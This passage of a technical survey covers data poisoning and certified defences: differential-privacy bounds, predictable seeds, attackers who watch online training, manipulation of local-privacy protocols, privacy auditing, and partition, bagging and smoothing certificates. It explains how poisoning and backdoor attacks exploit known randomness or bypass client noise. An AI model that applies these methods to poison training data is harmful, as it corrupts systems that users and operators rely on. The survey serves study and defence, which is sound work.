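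This does not contradict the result for deterministic learners, even though the learner is deterministic once r is fixed. If r is 0.3, for example, the converted learner switches from ham to spam when about 47.4% of the labels are spam, and it would do terribly on a newsletter that 47.4% of recipients dislike. But the data distribution is fixed before r is drawn, so it usually isn't near the point where the learner switches.

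The theorem therefore does not cover an attacker who sees r and then chooses its target. If r is 0.3, such an attacker can look for an input whose p is already close to 0.3. The same problem arises if the victim uses one fixed r for every task.

The theorem is also limited to two labels and one target input. Suppose an attacker wants one message to be marked as spam and another as ham. The converted learner gives this result when r is at most the first message's p and above the second's. One poisoned dataset might achieve this for r between 0.2 and 0.5, and another for r between 0.5 and 0.8. An attacker who cannot see r succeeds 30% of the time, and one who can see it succeeds 60%. Seeing r may similarly help an attacker who wants to change one prediction while leaving others intact. The theorem does not apply to many of the cost functions that Ma and colleagues allow, because they depend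 on several predictions or on the parameters themselves.

The conversion also has practical drawbacks. The theorem uses the exact value of p, which a real learner would have to estimate by training many times. An attacker who knew the random numbers behind all those runs could tailor edits to them, but would gain less as the number of runs grew. The converted learner's answers may not match those of any model of the original kind.

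### How much error remains

Chornomaz and colleagues also determined how well the best randomised learner can do. They measure its excess error, the amount by which its error rate under attack exceeds OPT. If the attacker can replace a fraction η of the data, the smallest achievable excess error is, up to logarithmic factors,

√(dη)

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the available rules are. It is the largest number of inputs for which the rules can produce every possible combination of labels. If the only input is one newsletter, and some rules call it spam while others call it ham, d is 1.

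The square root is easiest to explain with a single newsletter, which is equivalent to a biased coin. Let F(q) be the probability that the learner answers "spam" after training on clean data in which a share q of the labels are "spam". Suppose η is 1%.

1. A good learner should usually answer "ham" when q is 40% and "spam" when q is 60%. If F(40%) is above 1/4 or F(60%) is below 3/4, the learner has an excess error of more than 5 percentage points even without an attack.
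2. Otherwise, F rises by at least 50 percentage points between q = 40% and q = 60%. That range contains ten steps of two percentage points each, so F has to rise by at least 5 points in one of them.
3. Consider a newsletter whose q is in the middle of that step. If the target's label is spam, the attacker lowers the share of spam labels by one point, and if it is ham, the attacker raises the share by one point.
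4. This adds at least half of the rise, or 2.5 percentage points, to the error rate.

For a general η, the range is 2√η wide and contains 1/√η steps of width 2η. F rises by at least √η/2 in one of them, and the excess error is at least √η/4.

A learner does best if it spreads the rise in F evenly over this range. A majority vote over 10,000 labels does so badly because nearly all of the rise happens between 49% and 51%. A vote over a random subsample of about 1/η labels spreads the rise over a range about √η wide, and its excess error is of order √η.

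With d different newsletters, each makes up 1/d of the data. The attacker knows which one is the target and can make all its edits there, changing a share dη of that newsletter's copies. Replacing η with dη gives √(dη). But the learner might infer how people feel about one newsletter from their labels on the others. Chornomaz and colleagues prevent this by drawing each newsletter's share of spam labels independently at random.

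A vote over a subsample isn't enough to achieve this rate for every set of rules. If there are m rules, Chornomaz and colleagues have the learner pick rule h with probability proportional to

e^(−t·L(h)), with t = √(ln m / η)

where L(h) is the share of the training data that h gets wrong. Differential privacy researchers call this the exponential mechanism. Editing a share η of the data changes each L(h) by at most η, and therefore changes each rule's probability by a factor of at most e^(2tη). A larger t makes the learner more accurate on clean data but easier to manipulate. This choice of t balances the two, and the excess error is of order √(η ln m) when there is enough data. If there are infinitely many rules, the learner first makes a finite list of them, using a random subsample small enough that it probably contains no poison.

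The constants in these bounds are too large for practical guarantees. The upper bound, 36 √(dη) ln(e/(dη)), is below 100% only if dη is less than about four in a million. The lower bound is √(dη)/36. Collecting more data does not remove the excess error, because for every learner there is one fixed distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of order √(dη) at infinitely many dataset sizes.

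### Predictable seeds and control of the noise

A computer usually generates its "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed and the generator can reproduce them. Programmers often fix the seed so that others can repeat their results. If the seed is in published code and the attacker can still edit the data, the attacker can predict the random numbers. Some generators are also predictable without the seed. Anyone who sees 624 consecutive raw outputs of the Mersenne Twister, the default generator in Python's standard library, can calculate all later ones.

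Partial knowledge can help too. Suppose an office seeds each training run with the time in seconds, and the attacker knows the minute in which training will start. It has 60 possible seeds to consider and can choose the dataset with the lowest average cost over those 60. If s stands for whatever the attacker learns about b, its cost is

E_s[ min over D̃ in B(D, k) of E[ C( M(D̃, b) ) | s ] ]

which lies between J_known and J_hidden.

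The simplest remedy is to draw the seed from a secure generator after collecting all the data. The victim can publish the seed after training if it will not reuse that seed. A differentially private learner should never publish its seed, because anyone who has it can compute the noise b and subtract it from the output to recover the model without noise.

An attacker who controls the noise is stronger than one who only sees it. It can pick the combination of b and D̃ with the lowest cost, and the threshold trick gives no protection. In the one-bit example, the attacker would set r to 0 and get a 1 every time without changing the bit. For a neural network trained on small batches, b includes the order in which training goes through the data. An attacker with access to the program that shuffles the data therefore controls part of b, even without access to the rest of the training code.

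### When one success is enough

J is the average cost of one training run, but many systems retrain regularly. If each run draws fresh noise and the attack succeeds with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success in T runs is

1 − (1 − p)^T

The one-bit learner outputs 1 in 25% of runs even if the attacker does nothing, so the chance of getting at least one 1 in ten runs is 94%. The 2% risk for the learner trained on 50 emails also grows with repeated training. If the office retrains every week and the four edited emails stay on file, the chance that at least one of the year's 52 subsamples contains an edited email is about 65%. An edited email in the subsample doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds, but the attacker gets 52 chances a year, while the 2% figure covers only one.

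Whether this matters depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to get one malicious attachment past a filter can keep sending it until retraining produces a model that lets it through. A rival bidder who needs the filter to block an invitation on one day gets only one draw, unless the office retrains that day. For an attacker who can keep trying, the probability of at least one success is a better measure than J.

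Drawing b once and reusing it would prevent these repeated chances, but the attacker could then study the released models and gradually work out b.

### Attackers who watch training

When a system learns continuously from its users, an attacker can respond to what the model has already learned, unlike the attacker in the game of Ma and colleagues. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, motivated partly by language models that learn from user feedback.

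In one setting, the learner updates its parameters after each new item, and each item comes from the attacker with a fixed probability η. The attacker sees all the parameter values so far before choosing its next item, so it knows the effects of all past noise but not the next draw. This threat model therefore falls between those where the randomness is hidden from the attacker and those where it is known. Seeing the parameters most obviously helps an attacker who wants them to settle at a particular value, because it can push them up when they are too low and down when they are too high. An attacker who had to choose all its items in advance could not correct for the noise in this way.

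Bose and colleagues derive an upper limit on the harm that any such attacker can do in the long run. Let ℓ(θ) be the harm when the parameters are θ, z the attacker's item, and θ′ the parameters after the next update. For any function λ of the parameters,

long-run average of ℓ ≤ max over θ and z of { ℓ(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) }

Once the process has settled down, the average value of λ stays the same from one step to the next, so the two λ terms cancel on average. The average of the whole expression is then the average harm, which can't exceed the expression's maximum. A badly chosen λ still gives a valid limit, but one too high to be useful. Bose and colleagues search among quadratic functions for a λ that makes the limit small.

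Bose and colleagues tested the method on linear classifiers for pairs of image classes, with 1% to 5% of the items poisoned. They tried two attacks that adjust each poisoned item to the current parameters, and one that flips labels. All three did less harm than the calculated limit, as they should if the limit is correct. The method depends on simple update rules, and Bose and colleagues leave neural networks to future work.

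In another experiment, the learner estimates an average and adds noise to every update as a defence. Bose and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the error under attack. That result is hard to explain because the update is linear, so an attacker who sees everything could subtract the effect of past noise and attack as if there were none. The squared error would then be the same as without noise, plus the variance of the noise. If the noise did help in the experiment, the attack they tested was probably not the strongest possible.

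### Users who choose their own noise

In local differential privacy, each user's device adds noise to that user's data before sending it, so nobody has to trust the organisation collecting it. Google and Apple have both used such systems. Users, some of whom may be attackers, therefore control the noise that protects against poisoning in the model of Ma and colleagues.

*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) compares two kinds of dishonest user. Those who ignore the noise and send whatever message they like can do far more damage than those who lie about their data but let their devices add the noise honestly.

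Suppose 10,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each device sends the true answer with probability 55% and the opposite with probability 45%. This is the one-bit learner with more noise, and ε is about 0.2. About 45% of the messages will be "yes" if nobody's true answer is "yes", and about 55% will be if everybody's is. To estimate the true share of "yes" answers, the collector has to map this ten-point range onto 0% to 100%, which multiplies every deviation by ten.

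Suppose that 100 people whose true answer is "no" want to raise the estimated share of "yes" answers. If they lie to their devices, each person's chance of sending "yes" rises from 45% to 55%, and the estimate rises by one percentage point on average, the same as if they had lied in a survey without noise. If they bypass the noise and always send "yes", the estimate rises by 5.5 points.

In general, m users who lie about their data can shift an average by about m/n, but m users who choose their own messages can shift it by about m/(εn). Cheu and colleagues prove that every protocol with a single round of messages has this weakness when ε is small. The distortion grows with the number of possible answers. If each user reports one word from a dictionary of d words, the attackers can distort the estimated word frequencies by about m√d/(εn), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a dictionary of 10,000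 words, √d is 100.

More noise (a smaller ε) therefore reduces each training item's influence on the model when the victim adds it, but increases a dishonest user's influence when users add it themselves, because the collector must then amplify their messages. A dishonest user gains influence in the same way when a model is trained on gradients (the directions in which to adjust its parameters) that users compute and randomise on their own devices.

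The error an attacker can cause also depends on the protocol. In a simple version of the dictionary survey, each device sends one noisy bit for every word, and m dishonest users can cause an error of about md/(εn). The best protocols lower this error by a factor of about √d by reducing each user's report to a single bit, usually with a random string that everyone can see. Cheu and colleagues therefore distinguish attackers who pick which users to corrupt before seeing the string from those who pick afterwards. For one problem, answering many statistical queries at once, they prove that their protocol is robust only against attackers who pick before.

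*Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Li, Li and colleagues) considers an attacker who wants a particular result rather than the largest possible error. If a company surveys its customers' incomes, for example, a rival might use fake respondents to move the average and variance to chosen values. The attacker estimates the genuine customers' data from earlier published reports or by compromising a few customers.

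One of the protocols Li and colleagues attack accepts values between −1 and 1 and turns them into messages between about −40 and 40 when ε is 0.1. An honest user's messages average out to the true value, but a fake user who bypasses the noise can send 40. Li and colleagues found that such an attacker needs fewer fake users and gets closer to its target than one who feeds false values through the noise.

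They also found that this attack works better when ε is large, whereas Cheu and colleagues found that a small ε helps the attacker. Both findings can be right because the attackers have different goals. A small ε requires amplification, which helps an attacker who wants to push the estimate as far as possible. But an attacker who wants to hit an exact value also has to deal with the honest users' noise, which is still hidden and grows as ε shrinks.

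Cheu and colleagues recommend checking that each device runs the correct software, or using cryptographic methods that imitate a trusted collector. Such methods include secure multiparty computation, in which the users' devices jointly compute the result without revealing their data, and shuffling, which mixes the messages so that nobody knows who sent which. Shuffling lets each device add less noise for the same privacy, so the collector doesn't have to amplify the messages as much.

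## What can be proved when at most k items are changed

If the victim adds the noise and keeps the random draw secret, differential privacy limits how far an attacker can reduce J, its expected cost. Ma and colleagues derive this limit from the definition of differential privacy alone, so it holds for every private learner and every attack within the budget, but it weakens exponentially with the number of edits. Defences that train many models and take a vote can often give stronger guarantees, and some of them need no secret randomness.

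### From one edit to k

Suppose the attack either succeeds, which costs the attacker 0, or fails, which costs it 1. J is then the probability of failure. Let S be the set of models for which the attack fails. The definition of ε-differential privacy applies to any set of models, so if D and D̃ differ by one item,

P( M(D, b) ∈ S ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(D̃, b) ∈ S )

The probability on the left is J(D) and the one on the right is J(D̃). After one edit, the attacker's cost is therefore at least e^(−ε) J(D).

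The same argument works for any cost C ≥ 0. For each number a, let S_a be the set of models that cost the attacker more than a. The average of a non-negative quantity is the integral, over all a, of the probability that it exceeds a. The privacy inequality holds for every S_a, so it also holds for the integral:

J(D) = ∫₀^∞ P( M(D, b) ∈ S_a ) da ≤ e^ε ∫₀^∞ P( M(D̃, b) ∈ S_a ) da = e^ε J(D̃)

An attacker with k edits can make them one at a time, passing through k − 1 intermediate datasets. Each step leaves at least e^(−ε) of the previous cost, so

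J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε) J(D)

Dividing J by τ therefore takes at least (ln τ)/ε edits, rounded up.

| ε | Share of J left after one edit, at least | Edits needed to halve J, at least | Edits needed to cut J to a tenth, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 7 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 60.7% | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 1 | 1 |

At ε = 8 the bound is nearly empty after a single edit.

Any better bound has to use facts about the learner other than ε. The one-bit learner that flips its answer a quarter of the time meets this bound exactly for one edit, since the attacker's failure rate falls from 75% to 25% and e^ε is 3. For larger budgets, an example is a learner that takes a list of bits and reports 0 with probability ½e^(−εm) and 1 otherwise, where m is the number of 1s in the list. This learner is ε-differentially private. If the list starts as all 0s and the attacker wants a report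 of 1, each 0 it changes to a 1 divides its chance of failure by exactly e^ε.

The proof's first inequality requires the noise b to be hidden from the attacker, because it fixes the two datasets and takes both probabilities over the draw of b. An attacker who sees b can choose a different D̃ for each draw, so the inequality does not apply to that attacker. The bound still holds if the attacker picks D̃ at random, independently of b, because it holds for each dataset the attacker might pick and therefore for the average over them.

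The number of steps in the proof also depends on what "differ by one item" means. Ma and colleagues' attacker may alter, add or delete items, so ε must cover all three kinds of change. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) points out that differential privacy usually covers adding or removing items. Under that definition, each replacement takes two steps, a removal and an addition, so the bound for k replacements becomes e^(−2kε) J(D). At ε = 0.1, the attacker might then halve J with 4 replacements instead of 7, and cut it to a tenth with 12 instead of 24.

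### Negative costs and the (ε, δ) version

For a cost C ≤ 0, as in a label-aversion attack, the same proof, with sets of models that cost less than a, gives

J(D̃) ≥ e^(kε) J(D)

Both sides are negative, so this limits how far below zero the attacker can push J. If J is −0.3 on clean data and ε is 0.1, seven edits cannot take it below about −0.60. Without privacy there might be no limit, because the logistic loss can grow without bound.

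For an attack that either succeeds or fails, both versions of the bound apply, and they can give very different limits. Suppose the attack would succeed 1% of the time on clean data, ε is 0.1 and the attacker makes seven edits. If failure has a cost of 1, the first version keeps the failure rate above 49%, which allows a success rate of up to 51%. If success has a cost of −1 instead, the second version lets the success rate at most roughly double, to about 2%. The attacker's aim is the same in both cases, so the victim can rely on the smaller figure. The second version also gives a limited guarantee at ε = 8. One edit can multiply the success rate by almost 3,000, but if the rate was one in a million on clean data, it stays below 0.3%.

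Many practical learners satisfy only (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the looser version with the added constant δ. The bound then requires a limit C̄ on the size of the cost. Otherwise, most of J could come from rare but extremely costly models, and the attacker could remove them all within the allowance of δ. With a = C̄δ/(e^ε − 1), Ma and colleagues prove

J(D̃) ≥ e^(−kε)(J(D) + a) − a, for 0 ≤ C ≤ C̄

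J(D̃) ≥ e^(kε)(J(D) − a) + a, for −C̄ ≤ C ≤ 0

(Three lines in the published proof of the second formula have the wrong sign in the exponent, but the theorem is correct.)

With a purely ε-private learner, J never reaches zero if it starts above zero, whereas the first of these formulas can reach zero after finitely many edits. This may matter little in practice. If J is 0.5 on clean data, C̄ is 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.00001, the bound reaches zero at 86 edits, by which point the bound without δ would be below 0.0001. Raising δ to 0.001 reduces the number of edits to 40.

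### The attacks of 2019

Ma and colleagues also built attacks to see how close an attacker could get to the bound. The attacker first picks k items and then adjusts them by gradient descent. At each step, the attacker draws a sample of the noise, works out how a small change to each item would affect the cost for that sample, and changes the items to lower it. Over many samples this reduces J. A simpler "surrogate" variant sets the noise to zero and attacks the ordinary, non-private learner, in the hope that the poisoned items also work on the private one.

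They tried two ways of picking the items. "Shallow" selection takes the k items whose adjustment would reduce the cost function fastest at the start. "Deep" selection lets the attacker adjust every item, with a penalty for large changes, and then takes the k items that changed the most. Deep selection with sampled noise was generally the best of the four combinations, so accounting for the noise was usually worthwhile.

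Most of the tests used 317 synthetic two-dimensional points and a differentially private logistic regression with ε = 0.1. The table shows the cost J after the attacker altered ten points or all of them.

| Attacker's aim | J after 10 edits | J after 317 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Large errors on an evaluation set (label-aversion) | −0.60 | −1.79 |
| Chosen labels on an evaluation set (label-targeting) | 0.49 | 0.32 |
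| A chosen pair of parameters (parameter-targeting) | 3.43 | 1.20 |

(The paper gives 1.08 elsewhere for the last entry.) Ma and colleagues concluded that ten edits were not enough to reduce the cost significantly. The cost fell steadily as the budget k grew from 20 to 100.

The attacks also worked on the real data, 310 orthopaedic patients and 1,598 red wines, against both output and objective perturbation. But in all these experiments a gap remained between what the attacks achieved and the bound. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because the bound ignores how the learner works and because the attacks may not have been strong enough.

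The first cause must explain much of the gap, because the bound is very loose at these budgets. With ε = 0.1 and 100 edits, it allows J to fall to 0.005% of its clean value. The wine learner had ε = 1, so with 100 edits the factor is e^(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A parameter-targeting attack on output perturbation could not get near that figure, because the noise alone contributes ½E‖b‖² to J whatever the dataset. When Ma and colleagues fixed k at 100 and raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5, the attack came closer to the bound. That agrees with the theory, since a larger ε means less noise, but it is a weak test because the bound already ruled out almost nothing.

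### Poisoning as a way to measure privacy

Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, turned the bound around. If k edits change the probability of some outcome from p₁ to p₀, then the learner's ε cannot be smaller than

ln(p₀ / p₁) / k

A successful poisoning attack therefore proves an upper limit on how private the learner can be. It also shows how close an attacker can come to the maximum damage the bound allows.

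The experiments tested DP-SGD, the standard way to train neural networks privately. At each step, DP-SGD computes a gradient for every item in a small batch, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length (clipping), and adds random noise to the average. The auditor trains 500 models on the clean dataset and 500 on the poisoned one, counts how often the outcome occurs in each group, and allows for sampling error. Even with a perfect attack that makes one edit, the auditor can conclude only that ε is at least 4.54, with 99% confidence, because no one can establish from 500 runs that a probability is exactly zero.

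Ordinary backdoor attacks were poor tools for measuring ε. On pictures of clothing, one of them gave a measured ε of at most 0.11 even when the learner clipped gradients but added no noise, because clipping removed the large gradients the attack relied on. Without noise, the true ε has no proven limit. Jagielski and colleagues' attack places the poison in the direction where the clean data vary least, so that even a small effect is easy to detect.

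On shopping records, this attack gave a measured ε of 0.46, compared with a proven ε of 4. This means that one edit multiplies a probability by about 1.6, whereas the proof allows a factor of 55. An earlier method, which tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data, gave a measured ε of 0.04. Most of the measured values of ε were within a factor of about 12 of the proven ones.

The starting parameters accounted for part of the difference. Privacy proofs for DP-SGD treat them as fixed, but most programs draw them at random, so they are a further part of b that the attacker cannot see. In one test on the clothing pictures, again with a proven ε of 4, the measured value was 0.75 with fixed starting parameters and 0.20 with random ones. A victim who publishes the starting parameters could lose this extra protection but would keep the protection guaranteed by the proof.

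Later audits need far less computation. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a method by Nasr and others that obtains precise estimates from two training runs, using datasets not designed to be vulnerable. It also describes a method by Steinke and others that gives a lower limit on ε from a single run. These results narrow the gap between measured and proven privacy. They do not necessarily bring harmful attacks closer to the bound, because an auditor only needs to detect that the data changed, while an attacker needs the change to have the intended effect.

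### A tighter account of the noise

The bound on J can also certify predictions. Suppose the victim trains a private learner many times, with fresh noise each time, and uses the label that most of the models give. If 95% of the models call an email ham, 5% call it spam, and ε is 0.1, each edit can multiply the share that call it spam by at most e^0.1. After 23 edits, that share is still below half, so the prediction cannot change.

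For DP-SGD, a single pair (ε, δ) wastes some of the protection. Training takes thousands of noisy steps, and the errors from summarising each step in two numbers accumulate. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the whole privacy profile instead. This is a function δ(t) that gives, for each value t of ε, the smallest δ for which the learner satisfies the definition. With two labels, a prediction that a share p of the models give is safe if

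e^(−t) ( p − δ(t) ) > ½ for some t, positive or negative

where δ(t) is the profile for datasets that are k edits apart. Computing the profile for k edits directly is much tighter than chaining the one-edit bound k times.

The paper counts additions and removals, and it obtains a further improvement by treating each mixture of the two separately. With three edits, for instance, there may be three additions, two additions and a removal, and so on. Let u be the number of additions and v the number of removals. Each item enters a given batch with probability γ, so the number of edited items in the batch is random. In the worst case, what an observer learns from one training step is equivalent to seeing a single number and having to guess which of two distributions it came from:

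P = Σᵢ Pr( Bin(v, γ) = i ) · N(i, σ²)

Q = Σⱼ Pr( Bin(u, γ) = j ) · N(−j, σ²)

Bin is the binomial distribution, N(i, σ²) is a normal distribution centred on i, and σ is the amount of noise relative to the clipping length. A standard numerical method then combines the steps, which gives the best possible certificate for a victim who treats the trained model as a black box.

The formulas also account for several edited items falling in the same batch, where together they can shift the sum of the gradients by several clipping lengths. According to the paper, a 2023 analysis by Liu and others did not account for this, which would make its certificates too optimistic for larger values of k.

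The experiments used 50,000 small colour photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset), batches of 128 on average, σ = 3 and eight passes through the data. According to the paper, each step at these settings behaves much like adding normal noise with standard deviation σ/γ, or about 1,170. Over 3,125 steps, k edits then shift the outcome by about 0.048k standard deviations. With only two labels, a prediction shared by 95% of the models would survive about 34 additions or removals, or 17 replacements. By this rough calculation, private training can protect a neural network against a few dozen edits, but it reduces accuracy and requires training many models.

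### Separate parts and a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides a certificate without relying on noise. It divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by voting. A fixed rule called a hash function assigns each item to a part using only the item's contents. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of parts. Levine and Feizi also sort the items within each part and fix the random seed, so that each model depends only on the items in its part.

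Adding or deleting an item changes one part, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 50 models vote 38 to 12 that an email is ham. Twelve additions or deletions can change at most 12 votes, so ham still wins by at least 26 to 24. A thirteenth could produce a tie, which goes to whichever label comes first in the victim's list. The certificate is therefore 13 if ham comes first and 12 if it doesn't.

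A single replacement can change two votes, because the old item disappears from one part and the new one may belong to another. For the same 38 to 12 vote, the certificate then covers only 6 replacements. If the attacker can change only labels, the victim can assign items to parts by their features alone. Each label change then affects only one part, so the certificate again covers 12 changes.

The certificate holds even if the attacker knows the hash function, the seeds and every other detail, because it already assumes that each edit changes a different part and reverses a vote. The victim can calculate it from data that has already been poisoned, without seeing the clean dataset. Any clean dataset within the certified distance would have led to the same prediction.

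Levine and Feizi's results show how much this reduces accuracy. MNIST is a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The certificates are measured in additions and deletions in the first four rows and in changed labels in the last two.

| Data and permitted edits | Parts | Edits that half of the test images withstand | Accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| MNIST, any | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
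| CIFAR-10, any | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10, any | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10, labels only | 50 | 25 | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, labels only | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% |

More parts allow larger certificates, because a certificate cannot exceed about half the number of parts, but they also leave each model less data to learn from. With 3,000 parts, a typical model for the digits trains on 20 images and is right half the time, yet the vote is right 93% of the time. Photographs are harder to classify, and moving from 50 parts to 250 makes the models so much worse that the certificates shrink. A certificate for nine additions or deletions covers only four replacements among the 50,000 photographs, because each replacement is one deletion and one addition.

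The certificates cover many more changes when the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and it uses its own part of the training set only to attach labels to what it has learned.

Later methods improve on the plain vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each item in several models while limiting how many votes it can affect. *Run-Off Election* (2023) holds a second vote between the two leading labels. However, there may not be much room for further progress. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the best learner needs n clean items to get a prediction right, a dataset of N items can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, partitioning is optimal up to a constant factor, provided that the models trained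 on the parts learn as efficiently as possible. For example, if an office has 10,000 emails and even the best filter needs 200 clean ones to work, then under the conjecture it could not tolerate many times more than 50 poisoned emails.

A vote alone does not protect against a backdoor attacker, who also adds a trigger to the test input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* combines partitioning with random noise on the input. Suppose there are two labels and 90% of the answers, over all models and noise draws, favour the leading one. Without poisoning, the prediction is safe against any trigger smaller than 1.28 standard deviations of the noise. If the attacker can also corrupt 10 of 100 parts, the paper's formula lowers this limit to about 1.08. The theorem counts a replacement as one change, but if a hash of each item's contents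 determines its part, a replacement should count as two, for the reason given above.

### Random subsamples and random labels

Instead of fixed parts, the victim can draw random subsamples, a standard technique called bagging. In the version of Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, each model trains on s items drawn with replacement from the n in the dataset. If the attacker alters k items, a subsample avoids all of them with probability

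q = (1 − k/n)^s

At worst, every subsample that contains an altered item switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up. The prediction is therefore safe if the leading label's share of the votes exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2(1 − q), where q is the probability that a subsample contains no altered items. If 100 of 60,000 digit images are altered and each subsample contains 100 images, q is about 85%, so a lead of 31 percentage points is enough.

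The certificate uses separate formulas for additions and deletions. For a lead of 80 percentage points in the same setting, it covers 305 altered images, 353 added ones or 957 deleted ones. Deletions do less damage because they remove subsamples that may have supported the leading label but create none that could support its rival. Jia and colleagues prove that nobody can certify more without assumptions about how the models learn.

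With 1,000 models, they certified correct predictions for 91.1% of the test digits against 100 edits of any kind. They report that the privacy bound of Ma and colleagues certified no predictions against that many edits, even on the easier task of telling 1s from 7s. That fits with the bound being loose at 100 edits, but Ma and colleagues designed it to limit an average cost, not to certify individual predictions.

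Bagging's certificate applies to an ideal vote over all possible subsamples, which the victim can only estimate. The estimate is reliable with high probability if the attacker doesn't know the draws. With 1,000 subsamples of 100 digits each, 100 randomly chosen images would appear in about 15% of the subsamples. An attacker who knew the draws could choose the 100 images drawn most often, about seven times each, which would appear in roughly half of the subsamples. In practice, therefore, bagging, unlike partitioning, relies on keeping its random draws secret. Levine and Feizi also report that partitioning gives larger certificates than bagging for the median test image, on both digits and photographs.

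*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the random draws with a hash function, which limits the number of models that any one item can influence. The certificates above apply to each prediction separately, as if the attacker could choose a new set of edits for every test image, but a real attacker has to choose one poisoned dataset for all of them. The paper therefore also calculates the largest number of predictions that a single poisoned dataset can change, which can be much smaller than the number of predictions without a certificate.

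Randomised smoothing keeps every training item but adds noise to the data. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) considers what would happen if the victim flipped each training label with a fixed probability, trained a model, and repeated this many times. The prediction is the label these models would output most often. An attacker who flips a few labels can only slightly change how often the models would output each label. For linear classifiers, the victim can calculate the result without flipping any labels, so the certificate doesn't depend on keeping any noise secret.

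Partitioning also gives stronger guarantees than this method. On the photographs, smoothing certifies half of the test images against 175 changed labels, while Levine and Feizi's label-only version of partitioning certifies half against 392. For telling 1s from 7s, a specialised form of their method certifies every correct prediction, 95.5% of the total, against 5,952 changed labels out of 13,007. This number is presumably so high because the two digits form separate groups even without labels, so the labels are needed only to identify which group is which.

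### Exact certificates for small models

All of these certificates may be too conservative, since an attack just beyond the certified budget might still fail. Sosnin and colleagues calculate the exact worst case for ordinary training, without a vote or added noise. Their attacker knows the seed and the order of training, and sees the model's parameters at every step. Seeing the parameters gives it no further advantage, because it could calculate them in advance for any poisoned dataset.

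They write the attack, the whole of training and the final test as one optimisation problem. Each training item i has a variable sᵢ that is 1 if the attacker edits the item and 0 otherwise, and the sᵢ may add up to at most k. A further set of equations describes every training step:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

The gradients depend on the edited items and on the parameters, both of which are unknown, so the equations contain products of unknowns. The resulting problem is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program.

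A solver searches for poisoned datasets that do more damage, and it also proves a limit on the damage any dataset could do by ruling out whole groups of possibilities. If the most damage found equals the proven limit, the victim has both the best possible attack and an exact certificate. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate, though it may not be exact.

This is practical only for very small problems. Sosnin and colleagues used linear models and allowed an hour for each problem:

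| Dataset | Training items | Test items | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 80 | 20 | Replace up to 8 items |
| Halfmoons (artificial points in two classes) | 100 | 40 | Flip labels |
| Diabetes (progression of the disease) | 320 | 89 | Change up to 50 outcomes by a limited amount |

On Halfmoons, the solver found the best attack and proved it was the best only for budgets below six flips. Larger budgets are so hard because the number of possibilities grows quickly, from about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 to about 1.2 billion ways to choose six. The solver still produced valid certificates for six or more flips. On the diabetes data, the best attack made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling.

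Faster methods, including the one in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, calculate a range that must contain each parameter after every training step. The ranges can become far wider than the changes an attacker could cause, because the methods allow for a different worst case at each step. In all of Sosnin and colleagues' experiments, these methods certified an accuracy of 0%. The datasets were smaller than those the methods were designed for, so each edit had more influence.

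An exact certificate covers one seed and one order of the data. If the victim retrains with a new seed, the best attack may be different, and the solver has to start again.

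## Why the number of edits is limited, and how large the limit should be

All of these guarantees assume a given budget k. Someone still has to decide whether k should be ten or ten thousand, and whether the number of edited items is the right thing to limit.

### The argument for a budget

The case for limiting an attacker to k edits has five premises:

1. An attacker who can replace the whole dataset leaves nothing to defend.
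2. Real attackers can reach only some of the items.
3. The number of items measures an attacker's reach better than the size of each change does.
4. A defender can set an upper limit on that number in advance.
5. A guarantee against one edit extends to k edits.

Defence becomes impossible long before the attacker has replaced everything. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proves a general version of this. Let U and V be two data distributions, and let δ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. By editing a share δ of the items on average, an attacker can make a dataset drawn from U look exactly like one drawn from V. Suppose two offices get the same mail, except that invitations to tender, which make up 1% of it, are legitimate at one office and spam at the other, so δ is 1%. An attacker who relabels every invitation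 in the first office's archive makes it indistinguishable from the second's, and no filter trained on that archive can be right at both offices.

A rule against false labels would also stop this attack, so the limit doesn't have to be on the number of edits. Preventing the attacker from changing a certain set of emails might stop it too, although that amounts to limiting the number of edits to the number of emails outside the set.

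The second premise is true of most attackers, but their reach can be very uneven. In the factory sensor example of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, a flaw in one of three suppliers' devices may give an attacker who could reach none of the readings access to a third of them. This attacker still has a budget, but it is far larger than most defences can handle.

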